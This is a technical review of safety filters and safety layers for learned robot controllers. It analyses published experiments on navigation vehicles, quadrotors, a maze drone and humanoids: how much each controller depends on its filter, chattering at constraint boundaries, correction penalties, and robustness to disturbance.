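$$D=(Y_{11}-Y_{10})-(Y_{01}-Y_{00})>0 .$$

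A correction penalty can change what a controller learns from the filter, so an experiment that also varies the penalty has eight combinations to test.

### Navigation with CBF-RL

Yang and colleagues tested six of the eight cases. In their task, the controller sets the velocity of a vehicle that moves in a plane and has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle or a wall. They trained four controllers, with and without the filter and with and without a *safety reward*, their version of a correction penalty, and then measured success in 1,000 random environments.

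| Training | Success, filter off | Success, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51.4% | Not tested |
| Filter | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Safety reward | 91.9% | Not tested |
| Filter and safety reward | 92.7% | 99.0% |

In tests without the filter, training with it lowered success by 12.7 percentage points when there was no safety reward and raised it by 0.8 points when there was one. Adding the safety reward raised success by 40.5 points for controllers trained without the filter and by 54.0 points for those trained with it. Nearly all of the controllers' ability to succeed without the filter therefore came from the reward.

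Yang and colleagues report that both filtered learners converged faster than the other two and avoided violations during training. Without its filter, however, one of them became the worst of the four controllers, which the learning curves would not have revealed.

The run-time filter still helped the controller that had trained with both. Removing the filter raised the number of failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 environments.

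The table cannot show whether training through the filter improved the filtered system, because the plain and reward-only controllers never ran with the filter. If the plain controller had also reached 98.8 per cent with the filter on, engineers could have added the filter after training and got the same result.

Dependence on the filter can still be bounded without the missing figures. The filter-only controller lost 60.1 points when the filter was removed. The plain controller could have lost at most 48.6 points, because its success rate with the filter on cannot exceed 100 per cent. Training through the filter without a safety reward therefore caused a dependence of at least 11.5 points. With the safety reward, the same calculation gives a range of −1.8 to 6.3 points, assuming that the filter would not have lowered the reward-only controller's success rate.

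With 1,000 independent environments per test, the difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so it is no evidence of a benefit. The difference of 12.7 points has a standard error of 2.2 and is too large for the choice of environments to explain. But Yang and colleagues don't report the number of training seeds or the spread between them, so each row may describe a single controller, and another seed could have produced a better or worse one.

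### What the safety reward contributes

The plain controller's reward does little to discourage collisions. A collision subtracts 1 point and running out of time subtracts 10, while a single step at full speed towards the goal adds 20. A larger collision penalty might have raised the 51.4 per cent without a filter or barrier function, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

The reward-only controller also used the filter during training. Part of its safety reward depends on the distance between the proposed action and the action the filter would have applied, so the simulator has to calculate the correction at every step, even though the correction never reaches the vehicle. Comparing reward-only with combined training therefore isolates the effect of *applying* the correction.

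Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment should check the sign of the other part. Yang and colleagues describe it as a penalty for unsafe proposals, but their printed formula is

$$100\cdot\max\left(\nabla h^\top v+\alpha h,\;0\right),$$

which is positive when the proposal is *safe*. With $\alpha=1$ per second, it would pay 200 points per step for standing still 2 m from the nearest obstacle, ten times the reward for driving to the goal at full speed. The high success rates suggest that the code does something else. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a minimum in place of the maximum in their reimplementation, which makes the term a penalty.

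### Dynamics noise and a humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues repeated the navigation experiment with random noise added to the vehicle's velocity, using a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the top speed. Without a run-time filter, the noise lowered the success rate from 92.7 to 91.7 per cent for the controller with combined training and from 91.9 to 87.6 per cent for the one with reward-only training. With the filter on, the controller with combined training stayed at 99.0 per cent.

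The gap of 4.1 points under noise is about three standard errors, so it is better evidence for the training-time filter than the 0.8 points without noise, although it has the same weakness about seeds. Yang and colleagues also describe noise in *training*, so the figures appear to compare separately trained controllers, and some of the change could come from training rather than from the disturbance. The disturbance is mild if the simulator draws it afresh at every step, because the errors largely cancel. Over 100 steps, their typical sum is 2 per cent of the distance the vehicle could cover at full speed, compared with 20 per cent for a steady drift of the same size.

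They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with the filter and the safety reward, and ran it on the real robot without the filter. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and slowed or turned away when its operator commanded it to walk into them. On stairs, it could not see the terrain and relied on sensing the positions and motion of its own body. It climbed wooden steps 0.14 m high, concrete stairs outdoors and, in a separate indoor test, steps 0.3 m high. On the 0.3 m steps, a policy trained without the filter or the safety reward caught its feet and stumbled.

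These trials show that a controller can carry out the tasks without its filter, which a simulation could not show. The comparison policy lacked both the filter and the safety reward, so the trials do not show which part of the training made this possible. Yang and colleagues give no trial counts, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

### Several robots in one space

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) compared CBF-RL with their own method. They tested agents that set their own velocity, as in the original experiment, and agents that set only their acceleration and so cannot stop instantly. Each result covers three training seeds and 100 episodes per seed, with the filter off. The table gives the results for agents that see the whole scene.

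| Scene | Velocity control: episodes with a collision / agents reaching goal | Acceleration control: episodes with a collision / agents reaching goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 4 obstacles | 0.3% / 99.3% | 4.0% / 97.3% |
| 3 agents, 2 obstacles | 3.3% / 94.3% | 23.7% / 100% |
| 3 agents, 4 obstacles | 20.7% / 0.2% | 67.3% / 12.4% |

The first row supports the original finding for a single vehicle. With three agents, the controllers became much less safe, especially when they could not stop at once. In the most crowded scene, they rarely reached their goals, so learning itself had failed, and the collisions there are weak evidence about the effect of removing the filter. A low collision rate alone does not show success either. When agents under velocity control saw only their surroundings, they collided in just 4.7 per cent of episodes in that scene, but none reached its goal.

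### A quadrotor that loses nothing

Two quadrotor studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor with PPO to follow a moving target. Their safety layer corrects the motor torques to keep roll and pitch within 60° and make an energy-like Lyapunov function decrease. They do not describe any penalty for interventions. These are the average sideways tracking errors for two versions of the layer, one that solves its optimisation problem exactly and one that approximates the solution.

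| Path | Plain PPO | Approximate layer: on / off at test | Exact layer: on / off at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training path | 0.157 m | 0.062 / 0.062 m | 0.069 / 0.067 m |
| Unseen circle | 0.165 m | 0.043 / 0.043 m | 0.042 / 0.041 m |

Cesareo and colleagues report a 55 to 74 per cent reduction in tracking error even with the safety layer switched off. Switching it off barely changes the error, so the improvement must come from the trained network. This is much stronger evidence of learning than a test with the layer on could give.

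Cesareo and colleagues write that the policy internalised the constraint boundaries, but their tests with the layer off don't yet show that it behaves safely. Those tests report only tracking error and reward, not violations of the tilt limit. This matters because the circle test starts with the quadrotor far from its target, and a brief violation while it catches up would hardly show in an average position error. On the training path, a similar start caused violations even with the layer on. The roll reached 71.5° with the approximate layer, compared with 116.9° for plain PPO, and both exceeded the limit in 4,096 episodes.

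The comparison with PPO also depends on how good that PPO controller is. All six agents had the same training budget of about a billion steps, but Cesareo and colleagues don't report the number of seeds. On the training path, all five agents with some kind of layer beat plain PPO, including two whose layers work so badly that the quadrotor loses its target from a distant start. This could mean that layers help, or that the baseline run was poor.

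### A quadrotor that needs its layer

In the study by Yun and colleagues, a quadrotor has to fly a vertical loop under a 3 m ceiling. The safety layer projects each command onto the set of commands that leave a learned backup manoeuvre available. The network trains end to end through this projection, and the reward contains no safety term.

The removal test used the controller with the best tracking among ten seeds. The comparison was the *vanilla* controller, an ordinary tracker that was trained without the layer and then used as the starting point for the other controller's training. Each result is an average over 1,000 episodes.

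| Controller | Position error | Velocity error | Attitude error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with the layer | 0.50 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.26 rad | 100% |
| Trained with the layer, run without | 0.84 m | 2.11 m/s | 0.85 rad | 0% |
| Vanilla, layer added afterwards | about 0.91 m | 1.12 m/s | 0.45 rad | 100% |

The task makes the figure of 0 per cent almost inevitable, because the loop that the quadrotor has to follow rises to 3.5 m, half a metre above the ceiling. Without the layer, the controller overshot the ceiling by an average of 0.49 m at its highest point, so it reached about the height it was rewarded for reaching. Yun and colleagues did not report results for the vanilla controller without the layer, but it had learned to follow the same loop and would probably have crossed the ceiling too. The safety figure therefore does not show that training through the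 layer made the controller less safe.

Removing the filter also raised the position error by 70 per cent and more than tripled the velocity and attitude errors, even though the controller was now free to follow the whole loop. The network had learned to propose actions that work well after the filter corrects them. *Turning Safety into Competence* makes this adaptation a design goal. Each policy learns to work with its filter, so the robots always run with the filter they trained with.

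With the layer on, the controller trained through it had 41 to 45 per cent lower errors than the vanilla controller with the layer added. Part of that advantage may come from extra training, since the controller trained through the layer had 1.5 million more simulation steps than the vanilla controller. Part may also come from using the best of ten seeds. Across all ten, the typical position error was 0.59 m, 35 per cent below the vanilla controller's, and the typical attitude error was 0.42 rad, only 6 per cent below. These percentages are rough because other seeds may have started from better or worse vanilla controllers, but they show how much the choice of seed can matter. Training the vanilla controller for another 1.5 million steps before adding the layer would remove the difference in the amount of training.

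### A drone in a maze

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) ran all four combinations in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*. Their simulated drone flies through mazes using laser range measurements. Its network learns by imitation instead of reinforcement, copying the accelerations chosen by an expert predictive controller that has access to the map. The safety layer moves each proposed acceleration into an ellipse of safe ones through a fixed series of calculations, so the network can be trained through it.

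They trained one network through the layer and fitted another directly to the expert's actions, with the same starting weights and number of updates. They then flew both in six unseen mazes, from six starting states per maze, with three seeds. The table shows how many of the 108 flights reached the goal.

| Training examples | Trained with layer: on | Trained with layer: off | Trained without layer: on | Trained without layer: off |
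|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

With the layer off, the network that had trained through it reached the goal on fewer flights than the one that had not, by 12, 36 and 30 flights at the three data sizes. Removing the layer also reduced its successes more. The dependence $D$ is 54 flights with the smallest dataset and 24 with each of the others. Counting crashes would have missed nearly all of this, because only six flights in the table hit a wall, all at the same bend and with the same seed. The other failed flights ran out of time.

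With the layer on, training through it gained 42 flights at the smallest data size, but lost 12 and 6 at the larger ones. These differences are less precise than they would be if all 108 flights were independent. Every count in the table is a multiple of six, which suggests that the six starts in a maze usually ended the same way for a given seed. Counted over the 18 combinations of maze and seed, the gain is seven and the losses are two and one. The benefit of training through the layer with little data is therefore fairly convincing, but the advantage of adding it later with more data could be chance.

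Findeisen and colleagues traced one failure to the kind of stop that filters can create near a boundary. When they added the layer after training, the drone came to rest before a bend. Its sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network repeated its proposal and the layer kept reducing it to zero. The network trained through the layer proposed a similar forward acceleration there but a different sideways acceleration. The ellipse links the two directions, so the corrected command still had enough forward acceleration to move the drone.

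Adding the layer after training made the drone safer. In 72 further narrow mazes, the drone hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights when it used the network trained without the layer on the smallest dataset. With the layer added to the same weights, the drone never hit a wall, but fewer flights reached the goal overall.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Training signal against unsafe proposals | Does the training target cross the limit? | Equal training budgets? | Combination not reported |
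|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | None, or the safety reward | Sometimes, when an obstacle blocks the way | Yes | Trained without, run with |
| Cesareo and colleagues | None described | Not in steady flight | Yes | Trained without, run with |
| Yun and colleagues | None | Yes, in every loop | No | Trained without, run without |
| Findeisen and colleagues | Weak pull towards the expert's action | No, the expert obeys the limit | Yes | None |

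The two filtered controllers in CBF-RL differed only in a penalty, so the penalty explains the difference in their results. A penalty cannot explain why the quadrotor results differ, since neither quadrotor study describes one. The choice of metric does not fully explain that difference either. Cesareo and colleagues did not report violations, but both studies measured tracking error, and removing the filter changed it in only one of them.

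A better explanation is that the tasks differ in whether good tracking conflicts with the limit. On the circle, the target moves at 1.78 m/s with a radius of 1 m. Following it requires a sideways acceleration of 3.2 m/s², which takes a tilt of about 18° if air resistance is negligible. The tilt limit is 60°, so a quadrotor can track the circle well without approaching it. In the ceiling task, better tracking means a more serious violation. Lowering the tilt limit to 15° would test this explanation, because the quadrotor could not then follow the circle at full speed without breaking the limit.

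How the layer connects to the learner may also contribute to the difference. Cesareo and colleagues treated the layer as part of the environment, while Yun and colleagues differentiated through the projection, which removes the part of the update that would move a proposed action back from the limit.

The maze results show that a network can depend on the safety layer even when the expert actions it learns from are all safe. The network trained without the layer fitted its proposals directly to the expert's actions. The network trained with the layer mainly fitted its corrected actions to them, with a tenth as much weight on its proposals. Where the layer corrected an error, the training signal to fix the proposal was about ten times weaker, so the proposals could stay worse than those of a network trained without the layer.

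The same difference in teachers matters when deciding whether to add a layer during training or afterwards. The vanilla quadrotor had learned to follow a path through the ceiling, so the layer had to change its flight substantially. The maze network had learned from an expert that already obeyed the layer's rule. Even with the full dataset, the layer corrected about two fifths of the network's proposals, but these were typically only about 2 per cent outside the ellipse, so training through the layer had little left to improve.

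How large the penalty should be depends on the task. Markgraf and colleagues tested different penalty weights with a separate critic for penalties. Every weight reduced interventions on the pendulum and in building energy management, but only the larger weights did so on the drone. In navigation, where the best safe action lies on the edge of the permitted range, a low weight led to the best convergence.

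### Training a controller to work without its filter

Gadipudi and colleagues found that SAC controllers trained with a filter collided in about 98 per cent of episodes when the filter was removed. They give two reasons. Action aliasing lets the critic rate unsafe proposals as highly as safe ones, and the filter keeps the system away from near-collisions, so the learner has no experience of them. A correction penalty addresses the aliasing but not the missing experience, so without the filter a small error can still take the controller into states it never visited in training.

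The paper's own method deals with each cause separately. The policy learns from the recorded actions that were actually applied, and the algorithm uses the critic to evaluate only actions that the filter applied. At every update, the algorithm also generates artificial states in which agents are close to an obstacle or to each other and moving closer. It calculates the filter's action in each state and trains the policy to copy that action. This requires no extra simulation steps and no collisions.

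Without a filter, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. When each agent received the full scene, the same method led to collisions in 7.3 per cent of episodes under velocity control and 8.3 per cent under acceleration control, in tests with three agents and four obstacles.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how far such a policy can stray. Suppose that a policy controls velocity and starts in the safe set, and that its proposals miss the barrier condition by at most $\nu$. Then, for the distance margins they use, the margin satisfies

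$$h\ge-\frac{\nu}{\alpha}$$

at every step, however long the run. This is the bound of Kolathaya and Ames with the policy's own error in place of the disturbance, so exceeding the speed limit near the wall by 0.2 m/s is no worse than a drift of 0.2 m/s.

Engineers can calculate $\nu$ directly from the policy's proposals, without solving the filter's optimisation problem. A controller can break the barrier condition without hitting anything, so $\nu$ can reveal errors that a collision count would miss. But the measurements have to cover the states that the controller reaches without the filter, because filtered runs can leave out the near-collisions where a controller that has always had a filter is most likely to fail.

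## Oscillation between controller and filter in simulation and in flight

Most engineers will leave the filter on after training, and the controller and filter can then work against each other. If the controller keeps proposing forbidden actions, the machine can shake at the edge of its safe set without violating a constraint.

### How the cycle repeats

Suppose the vehicle's controller always proposes moving towards the wall at 3 m/s, and each command lasts 0.1 seconds. The filter allows a proposal if the vehicle would not cross a painted line within that time, and otherwise replaces it with a command to reverse at 1 m/s.

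1. The vehicle is 0.3 m from the line. The filter allows 3 m/s, which takes the vehicle exactly to the line.
2. The same proposal would now cross the line, so the filter reverses the vehicle by 0.1 m. It does this for three steps.
3. The vehicle is 0.3 m from the line again, so the filter allows 3 m/s and the cycle restarts.

The vehicle never crosses the line, but its command chatters, jumping by 4 m/s twice every 0.4 seconds. This differs from the closed orbits that Mestres and colleagues found in theory, because those can occur even when the applied action varies smoothly.

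Projection would prevent the problem here by stopping the vehicle at the line and holding it there. Abrupt switching can also spoil a task without any oscillation. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that switched between a task policy and a safety policy kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents, but also kept it from lifting the bag. A filter that made smaller corrections let the robot finish the task.

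Predictive filters can chatter even though they select the permitted action nearest to the proposal. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, attribute this to the standard filter's objective, which counts only the correction to the next action and so does not favour slowing the machine early. The machine comes very close to the limit before the filter makes a large correction, and the controller then drives it towards the limit again. Rapid commands may also take the machine outside the conditions under which engineers measured its dynamics. The model error can then exceed the bound assumed in the safety proof, so chattering can end in a violation.

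### Measuring chattering

Earlier work had described chattering only in words, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues proposed a number, the norm of the rate of change of the inputs. If $u_k$ is the applied action at step $k$ and $\delta t$ is the length of a step, the norm over $K$ steps is

$$\lVert\Delta u\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left\lVert\frac{u_k-u_{k-1}}{\delta t}\right\rVert^2}.$$

The shaking vehicle's command jumps 49 times in 10 seconds, each time at a rate of 40 m/s². The norm of these rates is $\sqrt{49\times 40^2}=280$ m/s². A single stop from 3 m/s would give a norm of 30 m/s².

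The norm is a sum, so it grows with the length of the run, and with the update rate if the jumps stay the same size. Its values are therefore comparable only between runs of equal length and update rate. Sharp turns that the task requires also increase the norm, so the same controller's value without a filter is a useful reference.

### A filter that looks further ahead

The remedy in the 2023 study is to make the filter count later corrections too. At each step, the filter simulates the controller for $M$ steps and minimises

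$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}w_j\,\lVert u^{\text{proposed}}_j-u_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where the weight $w_j$ shrinks by 15 per cent with each step into the future. With $M=1$, this is the standard filter. A larger $M$ makes an early, gentle correction cheaper than a series of hard ones later.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the filter on a Crazyflie 2.0, a miniature quadrotor. The target path for a conventional controller swung 1.5 m to either side, while the filter kept the quadrotor within 0.75 m. The table gives averages over five flights. The smoothing term, an older remedy, penalises every change in the command.

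| Measure | No filter | One-step filter | One-step filter with smoothing term | Ten-step filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-rate norm (m/s) | 2.59 | 30.26 | 15.86 | 6.18 |
| Largest correction (m) | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Steps corrected, out of 497 | – | 76 | 299 | 194 |

The one-step filter made the commands almost 12 times as rough as they were without a filter. A filter that looked ten steps ahead removed 80 per cent of that roughness and reduced the oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 cm, but raised the intervention rate from 15 to 39 per cent. A low intervention rate therefore does not show that a filter operates smoothly, because its few interventions can be abrupt.

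Another drawback of the smoothing term is that, in simulation, it changed a fast but safe motion that the ten-step filter left unchanged. However, the ten-step filter must simulate the controller, so it cannot be used with a human pilot, and each decision took about 60 per cent longer. With $M=2$, each decision took only 7 per cent longer.

The simulations also included PPO and SAC controllers for balancing a pole on a cart. The one-step filter still chattered there, even though its model was very accurate.

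### When a barrier filter loses its grip

Control barrier function filters can chatter for a different reason. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, used one to keep a falling quadrotor off the floor. Their safe set is an ellipse in height $z$ and vertical speed $v$. If $a$ is the vertical acceleration that the filter controls, then

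$$h=1-p_1(z-c)^2-p_2v^2,\qquad \dot h=-2v\,\big[p_1(z-c)+p_2a\big].$$

When the speed is zero, $\dot h$ does not depend on $a$. Inside the safe set, the barrier condition then holds for every action, so the filter passes the controller's command unchanged. In continuous time this would last only an instant, but software holds the command until the next update.

Just outside the set, the filter overreacts. Suppose that the filter uses the ellipse from the flights with $\alpha=1$ per second, and that the quadrotor is 1 mm below its lowest permitted height. If it is sinking at 0.1 mm/s, the condition requires an upward acceleration of at least 3.1 m/s². If it is rising at 0.1 mm/s, the condition requires a downward acceleration of at least 2.6 m/s², because speed in either direction reduces the margin. A change of 0.2 mm/s in vertical velocity, or a sensor error of that size, can therefore reverse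 the command.

In the flight test, the controller proposed a constant thrust, 5 per cent of the quadrotor's weight below hovering thrust. The filter's commands swung between 14 per cent of the weight below hovering thrust and 37 per cent above it, and the quadrotor left the safe set. Frequent updates are not enough to prevent this, since a simulation with 1,000 updates per second also chattered and left the set.

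Brunke and colleagues tried three repairs:

- Pulling the applied action towards a safe backup wherever the filter has little influence kept the quadrotor in the safe set and reduced the swings to about 2 per cent of its weight.
- Rotating the ellipse by 30° stopped the chattering.
- Replacing the ellipse with five flat limits also stopped it, but gave up a large part of the safe set.

*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) shows that safety filters commonly have states where they are inactive. Any single smooth barrier function with a bounded safe set has such states if the effect of the action on the motion does not depend on the state. The paper combines two barrier functions with elliptical safe sets, whose inactive states do not coincide. In flights with 60 updates per second, a single ellipse led to oscillation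 and safety violations, while the pair kept the quadrotor safe. The safety proof requires a short update interval. The simulation met this requirement at 10,000 updates per second, although the pair behaved much the same at 100.

### Training the controller to stop pushing

Instead of changing the filter, engineers can train the controller to propose fewer forbidden actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this with PPO and a predictive filter, first on a simulated quadrotor and then on a real Crazyflie. They made three changes to ordinary training:

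1. *Filtered actions.* The filter corrects each action during training. The learner's record keeps the proposed action, as PPO requires.
2. *A correction penalty.* Each step's reward loses $\alpha$ times the squared distance between the proposed and applied actions. Here $\alpha$ is the penalty weight and not the approach rate of a barrier filter.
3. *Safe resets.* Each episode starts from a state that the filter can keep safe.

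The third change rules out starting states that lead to a crash whatever the filter does, like that of the vehicle with weak brakes. The program draws a random starting state, and the filter searches for a safe plan from it. If the filter finds none, the program draws another state.

In simulation, the quadrotor had 5 seconds to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than its position limits allowed, so it could not track the path perfectly without violating them. It could earn up to 1 point per step, or 250 in total. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers with every combination of the three changes, using five seeds for each, then tested them from 100 safe starting states with the filter on.

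Combining all three changes gave the best return, the fastest convergence and the fewest violations in training, but ranked third for smoothness. Filtering the actions brought training violations close to zero, and the correction penalty made the applied actions smoother. Safe resets considerably improved both convergence and the final return. An unfiltered learner can use safe resets too, since the filter only has to approve the starting states. Part of the faster learning therefore comes from where episodes begin. The docking experiments of Hamilton and colleagues did not test this possibility.

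Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let every learner continue after a violation, so longer episodes cannot explain the faster learning here. They did this because unfiltered learners failed to converge when violations ended their episodes.

### The choice of baseline

A second simulated experiment compared the full method at four penalty weights with unfiltered learners that received a fixed penalty, $\beta$, for every step in violation. Tests again ran with the filter on, except in the third column. The returns exclude all penalties.

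| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Input-rate norm, filter on | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Unfiltered, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms |
| Unfiltered, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Unfiltered, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
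| Full method, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Full method, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Full method, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Full method, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that their method raises the return by up to 7.3 per cent over the unpenalised baseline and by up to 2.0 per cent over the best penalised one. The rounded averages in the table give 6.9 and 1.8 per cent. They also report input rates up to 75 per cent lower than the unpenalised baseline's, but only 7.8 per cent lower than the smoothest baseline's. Most of the apparent benefit therefore disappears when the unfiltered learner is also penalised.

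The highest return and the smoothest flight also came from different controllers. The full method earned its highest return with $\alpha=1$, where its input rate of 7.5 was 60 per cent above that of the best penalised baseline. Its low input rates came with $\alpha=10$ and $\alpha=100$. The fairest comparison is between the full method with $\alpha=10$ and the penalised baseline with $\beta=0.1$, because their returns are nearly the same, and there the full method was about a fifth smoother.

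These differences are uncertain because the published spreads combine variation between seeds with variation between starting states. The best controller leads the best baseline by 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 if all 500 test episodes are independent, but about 9 if the spread comes entirely from the five seeds. The unpenalised baseline's input rate averages 16.4 with a standard deviation of 17.0, so a minority of very rough flights must account for much of its chattering.

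Training violations fell from 82.8 to 0.22 per cent of steps, a drop far too large to be open to such doubts. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the filter's constraints, allowing small violations with a penalty, so that the filter could always find a plan.

### Smooth with the filter, lost without it

With a penalty weight of 1, the controller's return fell from 214 to 31 when the filter was turned off. The best penalised baseline gained 12 points in the same test because it could then follow the part of the path beyond the limits. According to the crossed comparison of filter use in training and at run time, training had made the first controller dependent on its filter.

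A weight of 10 left the average return unchanged at 210.7, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights still went badly wrong. With a weight of 100, the controller lost almost no return, but its return was below the best baseline's. All the controllers broke constraints without the filter, including those that kept their return. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept that the controller depends on the filter because they intend to keep the filter on, and their results are a strong reason not to remove it.

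### The cost in computing time

The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every training step, so fewer steps need not mean less computing. Learners with filtered actions and safe resets passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions than the unpenalised baseline. But each step of the full method took about five times as long, 11.6 ms against 2.3 ms. The computing time to reach that return was therefore

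$$\frac{5}{2.5}=2$$

times as long. The comparison with penalised baselines is less favourable. The fastest version of the full method needed 1.8 times fewer interactions than the fastest baseline, again at five times the time per step, so it took about 2.8 times as long.

The learners with filtered actions and safe resets reached 80 per cent of their final return in a tenth as many steps as the unpenalised baseline. Because each of their steps took longer to compute, this amounted to half the computing time.

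The filter's computing time matters less when the simulator itself is slow. For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained in a simulator that also ran the Crazyflie's internal software, where a step took about 16.4 ms with the filter and 14.4 ms without. At those speeds, even a modest reduction in interactions would make up for the time the filter adds. On a physical machine, the control rate sets the pace of training, so the filter adds no training time if it finishes within each control interval.

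### The Crazyflie flights

The controllers flown on the real Crazyflie were trained with random variations in the dynamics and added noise. They commanded roll and pitch angles and had to fly a horizontal figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. The maximum return was 375. Each entry for return and input rate is an average over five flights with the filter on.

| Training | Return | Input-rate norm | Training steps in violation |
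|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, β = 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Unfiltered, β = 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Full method, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Full method, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Full method, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

The input rates from the flight tests cannot be compared with those from the simulation because the simulated actions were rotor thrusts and the flight actions were angles, even though both published tables give the rates in metres per second.

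Against the unpenalised baseline, the full method raised the return by up to 20 per cent and cut the input rate by up to 35 per cent. No version of it beat the penalised baseline on both measures. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report a return up to 1.5 per cent higher than the penalised baseline's and an input rate 7 per cent higher, but these figures come from different controllers. The controller with $\alpha=1$ had the higher return, but its input rate was 39 per cent above the baseline's. Setting $\alpha=10$ kept the increase in input rate to 7 per cent but lowered the return to 2 per cent below the baseline's.

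Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the flight task was simpler than the simulated one and that the penalised baseline was cautious. They did not fly a baseline with $\beta=0.1$, which performed best in simulation, so the flight comparison may have lacked a stronger baseline. The flights also don't show which kind of correction penalty works best. Markgraf and colleagues cite this study as evidence for penalties that grow with the correction, but every filtered controller in the study's two tables used such a penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that this form worked best in preliminary trials but give no figures for the others.

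### A humanoid that fights its filter

On a larger robot, chattering can end the task. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) used two existing neural networks, TWIST2 and SONIC, that make a humanoid copy a reference motion. They had a Unitree G1 reach towards a point inside a forbidden sphere around a basketball. The filter held the hand back, which increased the tracking error, and the network responded by reaching forward again.

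When the robot ran a version of TWIST2 trained without the filter, it thrashed so violently that operators had to stop five of ten trials. It completed all ten with a version trained using the full method, which Mohnot and colleagues call CoFiT. The average change in the joint commands fell from 0.894 to 0.381 radians per step.

CoFiT combines the filter with penalties and with extra inputs that describe the nearest constraint and recent corrections. Simulations tested some of these parts separately. The table gives the change in joint commands, in radians per step, with the filter on in every test.

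| Training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.212 | 0.457 |
| Filter alone | 0.259 | 0.200 |
| Filter and penalties | 0.180 | 0.196 |
| Filter and constraint information | 0.197 | 0.162 |
| CoFiT | 0.174 | 0.158 |

Training through the filter alone made SONIC's commands 56 per cent smoother but TWIST2's 22 per cent rougher, so training with a filter does not guarantee less chattering. Giving the networks constraint information made both sets of commands smoother than the filter alone did, without any change to the reward. This information probably matters more for the humanoid than for the quadrotor, because the humanoid's obstacles moved from scene to scene while the quadrotor's limits stayed in the same place. A network that cannot sense an obstacle cannot turn away before the filter intervenes.

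On the real robot, SONIC needed no operator stops with either kind of training. After CoFiT, its commands varied slightly more (0.551 against 0.534 radians per step) and its tracking error more than doubled, from 5.45 to 12.17 cm. TWIST2's thrashing is stronger evidence that a filter and a controller can work against each other than that CoFiT is the best remedy, because CoFiT was compared with a network trained without any penalty for approaching obstacles.

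## Tests under disturbance, model error and noisy sensing

A machine in use may carry a heavier load than its engineers assumed, stand on a slippery floor or misread a distance. Whether a filtered system is robust to such changes depends on three questions:

1. Does the filter still prevent violations when one of its assumptions is false?
2. Does the filtered system still complete its task?
3. Is the trained policy itself more robust?

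To test the robustness of the policy itself, researchers have to vary the conditions with the filter off and compare the policy with one trained without a filter, as Yang and colleagues did with noisy dynamics. They also need results under normal conditions to measure how far performance falls. A controller whose success rate falls from 95 to 85 per cent is less robust than one that falls from 60 to 58 per cent, even though it still succeeds more often.

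### Inside and outside the design bound

Suppose engineers have moved the vehicle's stopping line back by 0.2 m to allow for a drift of up to 0.2 m/s. If they test with a drift of 0.1 m/s, the vehicle should stay behind the original line. The test is worth running because a violation would reveal a software bug or weak brakes, but a pass only confirms the design. With a drift of 0.5 m/s, the vehicle could settle 0.3 m past the original line, and only a test beyond the 0.2 m/s bound would show how quickly safety deteriorates.

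*MAGICS* (2024) trains a safety policy for a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot against simulated pulls of up to 50 N, then tests it in a filter on the real robot while a person tugs from different angles. The robot withstood the pulls for the full 25 seconds, with a peak above 120 N, more than twice the training limit. Peak force overstates the difficulty if the pulls are short, since 120 N for a tenth of a second gives the robot less momentum than 50 N for a second. The paper reports that its policy was more robust than a baseline trained with the same 50 N limit. Both policies ran inside a filter, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of having one.

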